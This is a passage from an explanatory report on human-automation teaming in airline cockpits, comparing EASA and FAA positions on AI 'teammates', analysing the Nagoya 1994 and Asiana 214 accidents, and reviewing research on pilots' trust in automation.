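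The argument's point about a sense of self has held up better than its point about shared mental models. Language models have made it easier to build systems that can discuss a plan and respond to objections, which in 2007 would have looked like a large part of sharing a mental model. But a first officer who puts the crew's needs first gives something up, and is also at risk if the flight goes badly. Neither is true of the diversion assistant. It is less clear that a team needs these qualities in every member to work well. Passengers care whether the assistant finds a suitable airport, and self-sacrifice matters in human teams largely because people have competing interests that could get in the way.

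In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people, when computers are most useful for what people can't do, such as searching huge databases or reading sensors that exceed human senses. He would rather they build powerful tools that leave people in control and responsible. He also argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can change the settings.

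EASA's scale is closer to the trade-off between automation and human control that Shneiderman rejects, because the user's authority falls from full to partial between levels 2A and 2B. A designer who followed Shneiderman might build the diversion assistant as a map of reachable airports that updates as the crew changes its priorities. The crew would get most of the same information without the system having to justify a recommendation. This design seems better when the crew has time to look at a map. During a cabin fire, the crew may want a single recommendation, and the teammate model is more useful.

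### Where the regulators disagree

"Avoid Personification" is one of seven guiding principles in the FAA's artificial intelligence roadmap. The FAA released the roadmap on 24 July 2024 at a meeting for subject matter experts, The Air Current reported. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) reports that the agency consulted industry officials beforehand. Slides the FAA (2024) presented to its research advisory committee that September still included the principle.

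| | EASA, Issue 02 | FAA, Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be a co-pilot? | A "virtual co-pilot" is an example of 2B | No, but it can perform autopilot functions |
| Can a pilot negotiate with it? | Yes, at 2B | No |
| Is it part of crew resource management (CRM)? | It needs an equivalent, "human-AI resource management" | No, but it can affect crew responsibilities |
| Is trust a goal? | Yes, it is part of teaming | The Roadmap avoids mentioning trust in AI |
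| Who is accountable? | The user, for the operation | The designer and maintainer, for the AI |

EASA and the FAA differ mostly in wording on CRM. EASA's "human-AI resource management" is meant to prevent errors such as a pilot and a system each leaving a task to the other, or an incomplete cross-check after a system replaces one of two people. The FAA could ask for all of this under human factors.

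Negotiation is a point of real disagreement. The FAA worries that personifying a system misleads pilots into expecting it to fail as a person would. When a first officer argues fluently for diverting to an airport, the captain can usually assume that the first officer has checked the weather and the runway. If the diversion assistant is a language model, it can argue just as fluently for an airport whose runway is too short. EASA's requirement that a 2B system explain itself would help, but only if the crew checks the explanation instead of judging it by how reasonable it sounds.

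EASA also wants to avoid personification, so it prefers the term "situation representation", but it is inconsistent. In the same chapter, it asks for a system that can modify "its individual situation awareness" on request, and suggests that a system could have "a greater awareness" of a changing situation than the user. These may be drafting slips, but they suggest that it is hard to write about teammates without describing them as people.

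The FAA's position also has a weakness. Telling pilots to treat AI as a computer gives them less help with a system that converses about the whole flight, because few pilots have used a computer like that in an emergency. The FAA gives a narrower system, ACAS X, as an example of AI already in aviation. ACAS X is the newest collision avoidance system, and its developers used machine learning to produce its risk models. It issues short commands in a narrow situation. Pilots are trained to follow a climb command from such a system even if a controller has told them to descend. Nobody calls it a crew member, so the FAA can fairly say that a machine can direct a pilot without being one.

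### What depends on the word

The word "teaming" has little direct effect on which rules apply, and companies would have almost the same work to do if EASA deleted it from Issue 02 and kept the levels. EASA uses the word for both Level 2A and Level 2B, but it expects 2A systems to need no change to the certification rules. It expects 2B systems to need new guidance, possibly some adaptation of the existing certification specifications, and at a minimum a revision of the operating rules on procedures and aircrew. EASA also considers 2A systems likely to be about as complex as Level 1 systems, and it wrote the objectives in its teaming chapter with 2B in mind.

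The indirect effect on design is probably larger. EASA's wish list for 2B includes diagnosing problems, arguing for a solution, and noticing from a user's voice that they may be deciding too quickly. A good first officer does these things, and EASA introduces its objective on reallocating tasks with the example of a pilot and co-pilot. Someone specifying a tool would be unlikely to ask for it to detect stress in a user's voice. This supports either the metaphor or Shneiderman's objection to it, depending on whether such functions work.

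The FAA wants regulators to set requirements by treating problems between people and automation as human factors problems, and as AI problems only where AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. This avoids EASA's difficulty in limiting its teaming objectives to learned components. But a regulator may be slow to notice a new kind of risk if it starts by assuming that the old methods cover it.

The regulators agree that the machine has no responsibility, but they emphasise different parties. The FAA reasons that when automation takes over an operation from people, responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer. EASA holds that at Level 2 the user stays accountable throughout. These positions are compatible when a system is faulty, since the designer can answer for the defect and the crew for the flight, but they leave a gap in responsibility when a system meets every requirement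 and still makes a bad decision. Suppose the diversion assistant works as specified but discards the best airport and never displays it. The crew is then accountable for a decision it had no chance to check. Calling the assistant a teammate makes this gap easier to overlook, because in a human crew a colleague would share the blame.

The word "teammate" could do most harm by shaping what users expect. Descriptions of AI systems tend to become more human as people repeat them. EASA's definitions refer to a "system" and an "end user", but *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* restates 2B as an autonomous agent working with "human colleagues". For that article, three experts went through a safety culture questionnaire and judged how AI assistants might affect the answers. They expected both harms and benefits, but these were predictions about future systems.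 One of the questionnaire's eight themes is colleagues' commitment to safety, which makes little sense to ask about a machine unless staff already see it as a colleague.

EASA's safeguards here are uneven. It considers systems unacceptable in aviation if they could create emotional attachment, and it relies on licensing and training to prevent confusion about whether a user is dealing with a person or a machine. But although it expects some systems that simulate social interaction to hold spoken conversations, it sees no need for guidance on such systems beyond its objectives for collaboration.

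Experiments suggest that calling a computer a teammate matters less than how people work with it. Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon, in *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), had 56 people work with a computer on a desert survival problem, which involves ranking items by how useful they would be. The researchers separately varied whether participants shared a team identity with the computer and whether they were told that they and the computer depended on each other. Participants felt part of a team when they were told about this interdependence, but sharing a team identity did not have that effect. Those who believed they depended on the computer also rated its information more highly and moved their own answers closer to it.

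In 2019, James Walliser and colleagues tested the wording more directly in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents*. Having participants treat a partner as a teammate instead of a tool improved how they felt about the work and some of their behaviour, but not their performance. In a second experiment, participants set goals and clarified roles with the partner before starting, and performance improved too.

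Neither study tested airline crews in a cockpit, so the size of these effects in flight is unknown. By definition, a 2B system shares a goal and a workload with the pilot, which creates the interdependence that made people defer to the computer in the 1996 study. If that result carries over to the cockpit, the FAA can't prevent the effect just by banning the word "copilot". EASA would also have to consider that a system built to collaborate may make pilots readier to accept its advice, whether or not the advice is right.

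## What must a crew and a system know of each other's goals and roles?

A pilot and a system that share the work of a flight depend on each other, so each must take account of what the other is doing. Two human pilots do this through briefings, callouts and similar training. When a system takes over some of one pilot's tasks, its designers have to decide which parts of this shared knowledge it needs as data and which it must display. Research on joint activity lists the requirements for such teamwork, and two airline accidents show what can happen when a crew or its automation does not meet one of them. Neither aircraft carried an AI-based system, so the accidents can show which information people and machines must exchange, but not how well a learned model would convey it.

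### Requirements for joint activity

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from how people coordinate and asked what a machine would need to do the same. They named four basic requirements:

- The parties agree, often without saying so, to work together. Each will put the team's goals ahead of its own short-term ones when necessary, and will signal if it is dropping out. The paper calls this agreement the Basic Compact.
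- Each party can predict the others' actions well enough to plan around them.
- Each can redirect what the others are doing as conditions change. The paper calls this directability.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share, and they repair it when they notice a mismatch.

Common ground takes more than giving everybody the same information. The paper describes an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. The same problem arises in a cockpit. Both pilots have the panel that shows the active modes in front of them, but neither can tell from it whether the other has read it.

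Several of the ten challenges come from aviation. The paper notes that flight management systems often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. It also describes automation that compensates for a growing problem, such as ice reducing the lift on one wing, without showing the crew. The crew may find out only when the automation reaches the limit of its authority, and must then take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but the paper predicts that such alarms will sound too early or too late because the threshold ignores context.

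Klein and colleagues pointed out that a more adaptable machine may also be less predictable, and that operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it. At EASA's Level 2B, the system adapts during the flight. If it redistributes tasks to suit the situation, pilots could find it harder to plan their own work, even if each change is sensible.

Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation existing or in prospect in 2004 could fully enter into a Basic Compact, an agreement to coordinate toward shared goals. They thought some future systems might be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be. Designers don't have to settle whether a machine can make commitments, because an assessor can test much of the behaviour the compact requires, such as giving notice before the system stops doing a task.

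Ten years later, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), writing about robots, turned these ideas into a method for engineers in *Coactive Design*. They objected to treating teamwork as a division of tasks, which tells each member what to do but little about how one member's actions affect another's. They proposed starting from interdependence, the relationships that members rely on to manage those effects. Some dependencies are "hard", because the work can't be done without them, as when a robot needs help to lift a heavy object. Others are "soft", because they only offer a chance to work better, as when one member mentions that it is running late. Their impression was that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

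Their method has designers list each task, the abilities it needs, who could perform it and who could support the performer. For every useful relationship, they then decide what each side has to observe, predict and direct. Giving either side too much information can be as harmful as giving it too little.

### How a pilot's task changes the system's

EASA wants each task to be "discrete and complete". In its example of a shared descent, the system manages speed and the pilot manages attitude. This example is a good test of the method because the controls can be separated but still have overlapping effects on the aircraft.

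Three forces act along the aircraft's path: thrust T pulls it forwards, drag D holds it back, and part of its weight W pulls it forwards in a descent or back in a climb. If the thrust points roughly along the path and the wind is steady, Newton's second law gives:

(T − D)/W = sin γ + (1/g) dV/dt

Here γ is the angle of the path above the horizontal, which is negative in a descent, V is the speed, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The system controls the left side of the equation through thrust and drag, and the pilot controls γ by raising or lowering the nose. Speed appears on the same side as γ, so when the pilot changes the path, either the speed changes or the system must adjust thrust or drag to hold it.

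Suppose that (T − D)/W is −0.055 with the engines at idle and the airbrakes in. This value is an illustration and doesn't describe a particular aircraft. The effect of the path on speed is then:

| Path angle | Speed with idle thrust |
|---|---|
| −0.045 rad (2.6° down) | Falls by about 11 knots a minute |
| −0.055 rad (3.2° down) | Stays about constant |
| −0.070 rad (4.0° down) | Rises by about 17 knots a minute |

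On the shallowest path, for example, dV/dt is 9.81 × (−0.055 + 0.045), or about −0.098 m/s². Over a minute, the aircraft loses 5.9 m/s (about 11 knots). Steepening the path by less than one and a half degrees turns this loss into a gain of 17 knots.

To hold the speed constant on the shallow path, the system has to add thrust equal to 1% of the aircraft's weight. On the steep path, the engines are already at idle, so the system has to use the airbrakes to add drag equal to 1.5% of the weight. If the airbrakes can't produce that much drag, the system can't do its task unless the pilot makes the path shallower, and its soft dependency on the pilot becomes, in Johnson and colleagues' terms, a hard one.

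The system needs data about the path the pilot intends to fly when it has to plan a speed change. To hold a constant speed, it can usually just measure the speed and react, as an ordinary autothrottle does. But suppose the aircraft must be 20 knots slower in two minutes so that the flaps can come out. If the pilot stays on the shallow path, idle thrust will take off about 23 knots in that time, and the system has nothing more to do. If the pilot is about to steepen the descent, the aircraft will gain about 34 knots instead, and the system should start slowing it now. The instruments show the same speed and path in both cases, because the cases differ only in what the pilot intends.

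The pilot needs matching information about the system, including its target speed and how close it is to running out of thrust or drag. A pilot who doesn't know the target speed might steepen the descent just as the system is trying to slow the aircraft. Dividing the controls between the pilot and the system has removed the risk that both will move the throttles, but each now depends more on information about the other's plan.

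### Nagoya: opposite goals

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which is on the thrust levers, at about 1,070 feet. This put the automation into the mode for abandoning a landing, so thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its planned path.

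The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage the go-around mode and correct the path. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, both autopilots engaged while the go-around mode was still active. The cockpit recording contains no definite instance of either pilot announcing this or saying why.

An A300's tail has two sets of surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The pilot uses the control wheel to move the elevators, at the back of the tail. The autopilot can tilt the horizontal stabiliser, in front of the elevators, to keep the aircraft on its commanded path. On this aircraft, pushing the wheel did not stop the autopilot from moving the stabiliser. The first officer kept pushing the nose down with the elevators, and within about 18 seconds the autopilot had tilted the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit.

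The captain took over at about 510 feet, 44 seconds after the autopilots engaged. He soon gave up the landing, and the thrust rose again. With the stabiliser still set far nose-up, the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and crashed 43 seconds after he took control. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The pilots and the autopilot had opposite goals. The crew had some knowledge of the autopilot's goal, since the captain had twice warned the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But they seem not to have known how the autopilot would pursue that goal when a pilot pushed against it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override function, and that unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual had contributed. Nothing in the cockpit warned them directly that the stabiliser and elevators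 were working against each other.

The autopilot had no data showing that the crew still meant to land, and it treated the first officer's hard push as a disturbance to correct. A human colleague who felt that push would probably have asked what he was trying to do.

Airbus already had a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot applied enough force to the control wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The conflict at Nagoya began at about 1,040 feet, so the modification would probably have ended it early. China Airlines hadn't yet installed it on this aircraft, and Airbus had classed it as recommended, not mandatory, until after the accident. The modification only required the system to treat one clear signal, force on the control wheel, as a wish to take control, without inferring the pilots' intentions in general.

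### San Francisco: a task that nobody held

At Nagoya, the crew and the automation were both trying to control the aircraft's path, but on Asiana Airlines flight 214 neither was controlling the aircraft's speed. The Boeing 777 was making a visual approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the type, with only 43 hours on it, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). The pilot monitoring was an instructor supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing.

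In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the aircraft was too high. The flying pilot chose an autopilot mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. This mode flies towards the altitude the crew has selected. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

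The autothrottle then changed to HOLD mode, in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots noticed. The flying pilot believed the autothrottle was still controlling the speed, and FlightGlobal reported that he told investigators he was "astonished" when it did not. At 500 feet, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 or so needed to stay on the right path. Under the airline's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the approach at that point. They became aware of the low speed and path at about 200 feet and began to go around below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died.

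The equation from the descent example helps to explain why the flying pilot's belief was so dangerous. At 137 knots, a descent of 1,200 feet a minute follows a path of about 5 degrees, on which the example aircraft would gain speed at idle. The 777 was losing speed despite its steep descent because its landing gear and flaps added a lot of drag. It needed thrust to hold its speed, but the crew were relying on the autothrottle to provide it, and the autothrottle was in a mode that left thrust to the crew.

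On older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to make a brief thrust adjustment. Roger Cox, the NTSB investigator who led the operational work on the accident, explains that with HOLD, the autothrottle senses the pilot's adjustment and gives way. This made the system easier to direct, but it helped only pilots who knew that moving the levers could also make them responsible for the speed.

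The missing knowledge was therefore about roles. The crew and the automation had compatible goals, since a safe landing needed a speed of 137 knots and the autothrottle could have held it. The autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both flight director switches, which control the guidance symbols on the pilots' displays, had been off at the same time. The monitoring pilot turned them off and on one at a time, so this never happened. Pilots seem unlikely to choose these switches as a way to restore speed control.

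Accounts differ on how much of the blame belongs to the design. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintentional deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of speed and late go-around. It listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to maintain speed, but argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft flying fast enough. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

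Robert Sumwalt of the NTSB said that other 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood the same interaction, according to FlightGlobal, which gives Asiana's argument some support. If several trained pilots make the same mistake, the mode probably conflicts with what pilots expect. But the crew's displays showed the speed throughout, and a pilot could have read it without knowing anything about HOLD.

### What EASA asks for

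Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has nine objectives for teaming, HF-01 to HF-09. They cover much, but not all, of what Klein and colleagues asked for.

| Requirement | Closest EASA objectives | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | The system represents the aircraft, its surroundings and the user's state (HF-01), reinforces the user's awareness (HF-02) and supports shared awareness (HF-03) | How to repair a mismatch |
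| Mutual predictability | The system extrapolates to the near future (HF-01) | Whether the user can predict the system |
| Directability | The system asks for cross-checks (HF-04), acts on rejections and arguments (HF-05, HF-06) and can change who does what (HF-09) | How both sides confirm a change |
| Signalling trouble | The system diagnoses a problem and shares its cause, a solution and the consequences (HF-06) | Trouble without a fault |
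| Goal negotiation | The system proposes and defends alternative solutions (HF-05, HF-08) | Changing the goal itself |
| Managing attention | The system selects relevant information (HF-02) and warns of poor decisions in time-critical situations (HF-07) | When a warning is worth the interruption |

EASA's separate objectives on explainability include giving notice before actions that affect the flight, so the gap in predictability is partly due to how EASA organized its text. The other gaps are more substantial.

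Common ground is the most difficult. To meet HF-03, EASA says that the applicant should ensure that shared situation awareness "reflects that of the end user". This gives priority to the user's understanding of the situation, but in both accidents that understanding was wrong. If the autothrottle at San Francisco had adjusted its data to match the flying pilot's beliefs, it would have recorded that something was controlling the speed. A better system would keep its own representation, estimate the user's, and draw attention to any important difference between them. HF-01 allows this by including the user's state in the system's representation. But an applicant could also read HF-03 as requiring the system only to agree with the user, which would remove the main benefit of a second opinion.

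HF-06, which covers abnormal situations, has a different weakness. EASA expects the system to recognise when it isn't functioning, when its output is inappropriate, or when its information is unreliable. But the autothrottle at San Francisco did what its designers intended in HOLD, and the autopilot at Nagoya also followed its design, so a self-diagnosis in either case would probably have found no problem. HF-05 and HF-07 are more relevant because they concern poor strategies or decisions by the user rather than equipment faults. To apply them at Nagoya, though, a system would have had to recognise that its own behaviour was part of the problem.

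HF-09 concerns changes in who does what. EASA's examples are a pilot telling the system to handle communications for the rest of the flight and a busy pilot asking it to run a single check. EASA wants each side to know the other's level of situation awareness. The accident at San Francisco suggests a more concrete requirement, that the system keep a task until the pilot acknowledges taking it back. Human pilots do the same when they exchange the controls, with one stating that they have control and the other confirming it. The designer would still have to decide what happens if the pilot never answers, perhaps because of illness, but keeping the speed safe seems a better default than doing nothing.

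Under HF-08, a system should offer alternative ways to reach the shared goal. Klein and colleagues wanted machines to negotiate over goals as well, because the original goal can become wrong when the situation changes. At Nagoya, the disagreement was about whether to land. EASA predefines the shared goal, so a system built to these objectives might propose good alternatives for how to land but be unable to question the decision to land.

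Another problem is that EASA wrote the objectives for Level 2B, while the autopilot at Nagoya and the autothrottle at San Francisco behaved more like 2A systems, from which EASA would ask less. 2A systems must still provide feedback and allow a veto, and EASA's ordinary certification rules for large aircraft require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously. These requirements seem adequate for a simple 2A system, but less so for one whose effects on the aircraft are as closely tied to the pilot's as the throttles are in a descent. How tightly the tasks are coupled would be a better guide than the automation level to how much the crew and the system need to share.

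### Who has the last word

Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft even when someone else is at the controls. European operating rules follow the same principle. The pilot in command keeps this responsibility when giving a task to a first officer or an autopilot, and therefore needs some way to take the task back.

In both accidents, the pilot had the right to override the automation and physically did so, but did not understand what he had changed. At Nagoya, the first officer could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot went on moving the stabiliser. At San Francisco, the pilot moved the thrust levers to stop a climb, not realising that this also ended automatic speed control.

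After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB recommended that the autopilot disconnect whenever a pilot applied a specified input, at any altitude and in any mode. The Japanese commission made a similar recommendation. But pilots can trigger an override without noticing if it takes too little force. In 1972, the autopilot of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami stopped holding altitude, probably because the captain had nudged the control column. The crew was busy with a landing gear light and didn't notice, and the jet descended into the Everglades. Designers therefore have to pair the override with a signal that the crew can't easily miss.

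Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk AI systems. People overseeing such a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output in place of one's own checking
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
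- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Article applies to aviation only through the sector's own rules. Its strength is that it calls for both understanding and the power to intervene. The crew at Nagoya had the power to intervene but lacked the understanding. By this standard, a disconnect button wouldn't be enough for an airliner's AI-based system if pilots couldn't tell when to press it.

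The stop button is harder to adapt to aviation. A factory robot can often stop where it is, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so it is safe only if somebody or something is controlling it. Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. At Nagoya, the crew used the autopilots for only about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed near its nose-up limit for more than 20 seconds afterwards. An aviation version of Article 14 should probably require the system to return the aircraft in a condition a pilot can fly, and to alert the pilot to anything unusual, such as an extreme trim setting.

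### When only seconds remain

A right to intervene is useful only if the pilot has time to notice the problem, work out its cause, choose an action and carry it out, and the aircraft then has time to respond.

At San Francisco, the crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet. The engines were at idle and needed time to build up thrust. At 1,200 feet a minute, the rate of descent a little earlier in the approach, an aircraft drops 100 feet in five seconds. The useful moment to intervene was at the 500-foot check, when the crew had about 25 seconds before reaching the ground at that rate. Pilots set such checks in advance because they know they may judge badly later. The practice is good, but it failed here because the crew continued past the check despite two clear signs that they should go around.

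The Japanese commission reasoned that people think less well under high stress, and that there is a limit to how thoroughly training can prepare a crew for situations it rarely meets. It asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the automation with that limit in mind. This makes the manufacturer partly responsible for avoiding designs that depend on a quick and brilliant rescue by the crew.

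EASA's objectives address this problem but don't fully solve it. Under HF-04, information should come early enough to "allow for timely intervention", and under HF-07, the system should leave the user enough time to act after a warning. A system can create that time only by warning earlier, when it has less evidence that anything is wrong, so more of its warnings will be false. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but it was designed for cruise. The NTSB suggested that an alert for the approach might need to consider speed, altitude and engine response time together. Such an alert would allow for how long a recovery takes, which a fixed speed threshold can't do.

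Another option is for the pilot to decide before the flight. Klein and colleagues described "policies", limits that people set on a system's behaviour and can change as it runs. A crew could agree, for example, that the system may add thrust if the speed falls below a certain value on approach. NASA has tried working agreements that settle such questions in advance. This lets the pilot direct the system while there is time to think. But a limit that suits most approaches may be wrong in an unusual one, so the pilot still needs a way to cancel it, and may have only the same few seconds to do so.

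The European Cockpit Association, the US Air Line Pilots Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations have campaigned together to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of airliners. They accept automation that supports both pilots but oppose using it to replace one of them. A second pilot can challenge the first, share the work in an emergency, and take over if the other falls ill.

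EASA agrees with them for now. It had been studying operations in which one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests, and the resulting 2025 assessment concluded that, with current cockpits, these could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two-pilot flying. This doesn't rule out a different answer for future cockpits, and Issue 02 still gives a virtual co-pilot in single-pilot operations as its example of a 2B system.

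The accidents only partly support the associations. There were two pilots in the cockpit at Nagoya and three at San Francisco, yet both aircraft crashed. But both investigations also found poor coordination within the crew. At San Francisco, the flying pilot didn't call out his change of mode and his colleague was probably busy with the flaps, so the second pilot didn't check the change. A virtual co-pilot wouldn't be distracted by the flaps and could read the mode directly. To replace the missing callout, though, it would have to detect that the pilot had misunderstood the mode and warn him while there was still enough height to recover.

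## How do pilots come to trust an automated system?

A warning from an automated system helps only if the pilot acts on it, which depends partly on trust. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. A pilot descending through cloud can't see the runway and could die if the guidance is wrong, so following it takes trust. The pilot would need little trust if they could check every output without effort.

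### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude, so trust alone doesn't determine what a pilot does. Lee and See describe how beliefs about a system shape the attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly a short manoeuvre by hand because setting up the autopilot would take too long, and one who doubts it may use it anyway because the workload is high.

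Trust can lead to two kinds of behaviour, reliance and compliance. Suppose a cockpit has a system that warns of other aircraft. Reliance is taking no action while the system is silent, such as not searching the sky for traffic. Compliance is acting on its alerts, such as climbing when it commands a climb. A pilot can comply with every alert and still search the sky, perhaps because the system has missed aircraft before. Lee and See often use "reliance" more loosely, to mean any use of automation.

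Pilots' confidence in their own skill matters too. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control manually or automatically. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few operators switched to automatic control, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure of the plant. They did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. Their reluctance to use automatic control may have come from too much confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the automation.

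### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the information that supports trust under performance, process and purpose. An autothrottle illustrates all three:

| Basis of trust | What the pilot knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how well | It has held the target speed on every recent approach |
| Process | How it works | It adjusts thrust to hold the target speed, but not in HOLD mode |
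| Purpose | Why its designers built it | It exists to spare the pilot constant small thrust adjustments |

The pilot flying Asiana flight 214 based his trust in the autothrottle on its past performance, but he lacked information about its process, specifically how its HOLD mode worked. Pilots can also misunderstand a system's purpose, for example by relying during an approach on the 777's low-speed alert, which is meant for cruise.

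Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, so trust in its purpose is trust in its designers' intentions. They also conclude that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with one. This could be a problem for machine learning. A learned model has no modes for a pilot to study, so trust in it would have to rest mostly on performance and purpose.

People judge this information by reputation and emotion as well as logic. A pilot could compare a system's failures with its successes, but experts seldom do this consciously. Pilots also judge by category and reputation, for instance when a colleague speaks well of the system or an earlier product from the same maker worked. They react emotionally too, perhaps with unease when the aircraft does something unexpected. In Lee and See's model, emotion influences analysis more than the reverse. If that is right, good reliability figures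 may do little to increase the trust of a pilot whom the system has recently startled.

Researchers disagree about which basis of trust comes first. Between people, trust often begins with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray looked for this order in two experiments with a simulated process plant and found the reverse. Faith mattered most at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read about the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its behavior.

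Later studies have cast doubt on this result. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability best predicted trust throughout. Jieun Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), describes three studies, the first with 12 male students at the simulated plant. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust, including in a driving simulator. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022), Long, Lee and colleagues saw the conflicting findings as a reason for further replication.

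The students in 2021 mostly used automatic control, while the original operators preferred manual control. This difference may matter because it gave the students more chance to see the automation being dependable. Unlike both groups, airline pilots learn a system's purpose and logic in training before they first fly with it, so neither order necessarily applies to them.

### Matching trust to the system

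Pilots can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

Suppose a camera system finds the runway on 98% of approaches in clear air, 90% in haze and 70% in heavy rain, and that each kind of weather is equally common. Its average success rate is 86%. A pilot who always expects an 86% success rate is right on average, but this trust has no resolution because it doesn't change with the weather. The pilot undertrusts the system by 12 percentage points in clear air and overtrusts it by 16 in heavy rain, where the system is most likely to fail.

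Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pilot with high functional specificity can distrust the camera system without distrusting the autothrottle. Lee and See report that people can do this, since a fault in one automatic controller didn't lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A pilot with high temporal specificity trusts the camera less as soon as the aircraft flies into rain, which degrades the camera's performance. A pilot may know about this effect and still be slow to adjust during a busy approach.

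### What the pilot and the situation contribute

Two pilots can see the same system perform equally well and trust it differently. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, in a 2015 review also called *Trust in Automation*, sort the reasons into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with personality, age or culture.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the risk, the workload and how confident the person feels that day.
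- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, both what the person has heard beforehand and what they find out by using it.

A trusting disposition isn't necessarily dangerous. Lee and See describe an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how capable a system is, but they treat this as a possibility to investigate.

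For situational trust, they cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own knowledge. For learned trust, they cite a comparison in which pilots trusted and used automation more than students did, apparently because the pilots were more familiar with it. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate how readily pilots hand over a task.

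### What a fault does to trust

Much of the evidence on faults comes from the simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and See summarise the experiments that Lee ran there with Neville Moray in the early 1990s. A fault lowered trust most strongly at once, and the effect then faded over time. Repairing the fault didn't restore trust immediately either. Lee and Moray modelled this with an equation in which trust depends partly on its own previous value. A simplified version is:

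T(t) = φT(t − 1) + (1 − φ)C(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, C(t) is the level of trust that the system's performance on that trial deserves, and φ, between 0 and 1, is how much of the old trust carries over. Suppose that φ is 0.6, trust starts at 8 on a ten-point scale, and a fault lowers the deserved level from 8 to 3. These numbers are illustrative:

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault persists |
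|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 3.6 |

Trust stays too high for several trials if the fault persists, and too low for several trials after a repair. A larger φ would make both delays longer. According to Lee and See, the full time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators used the automation.

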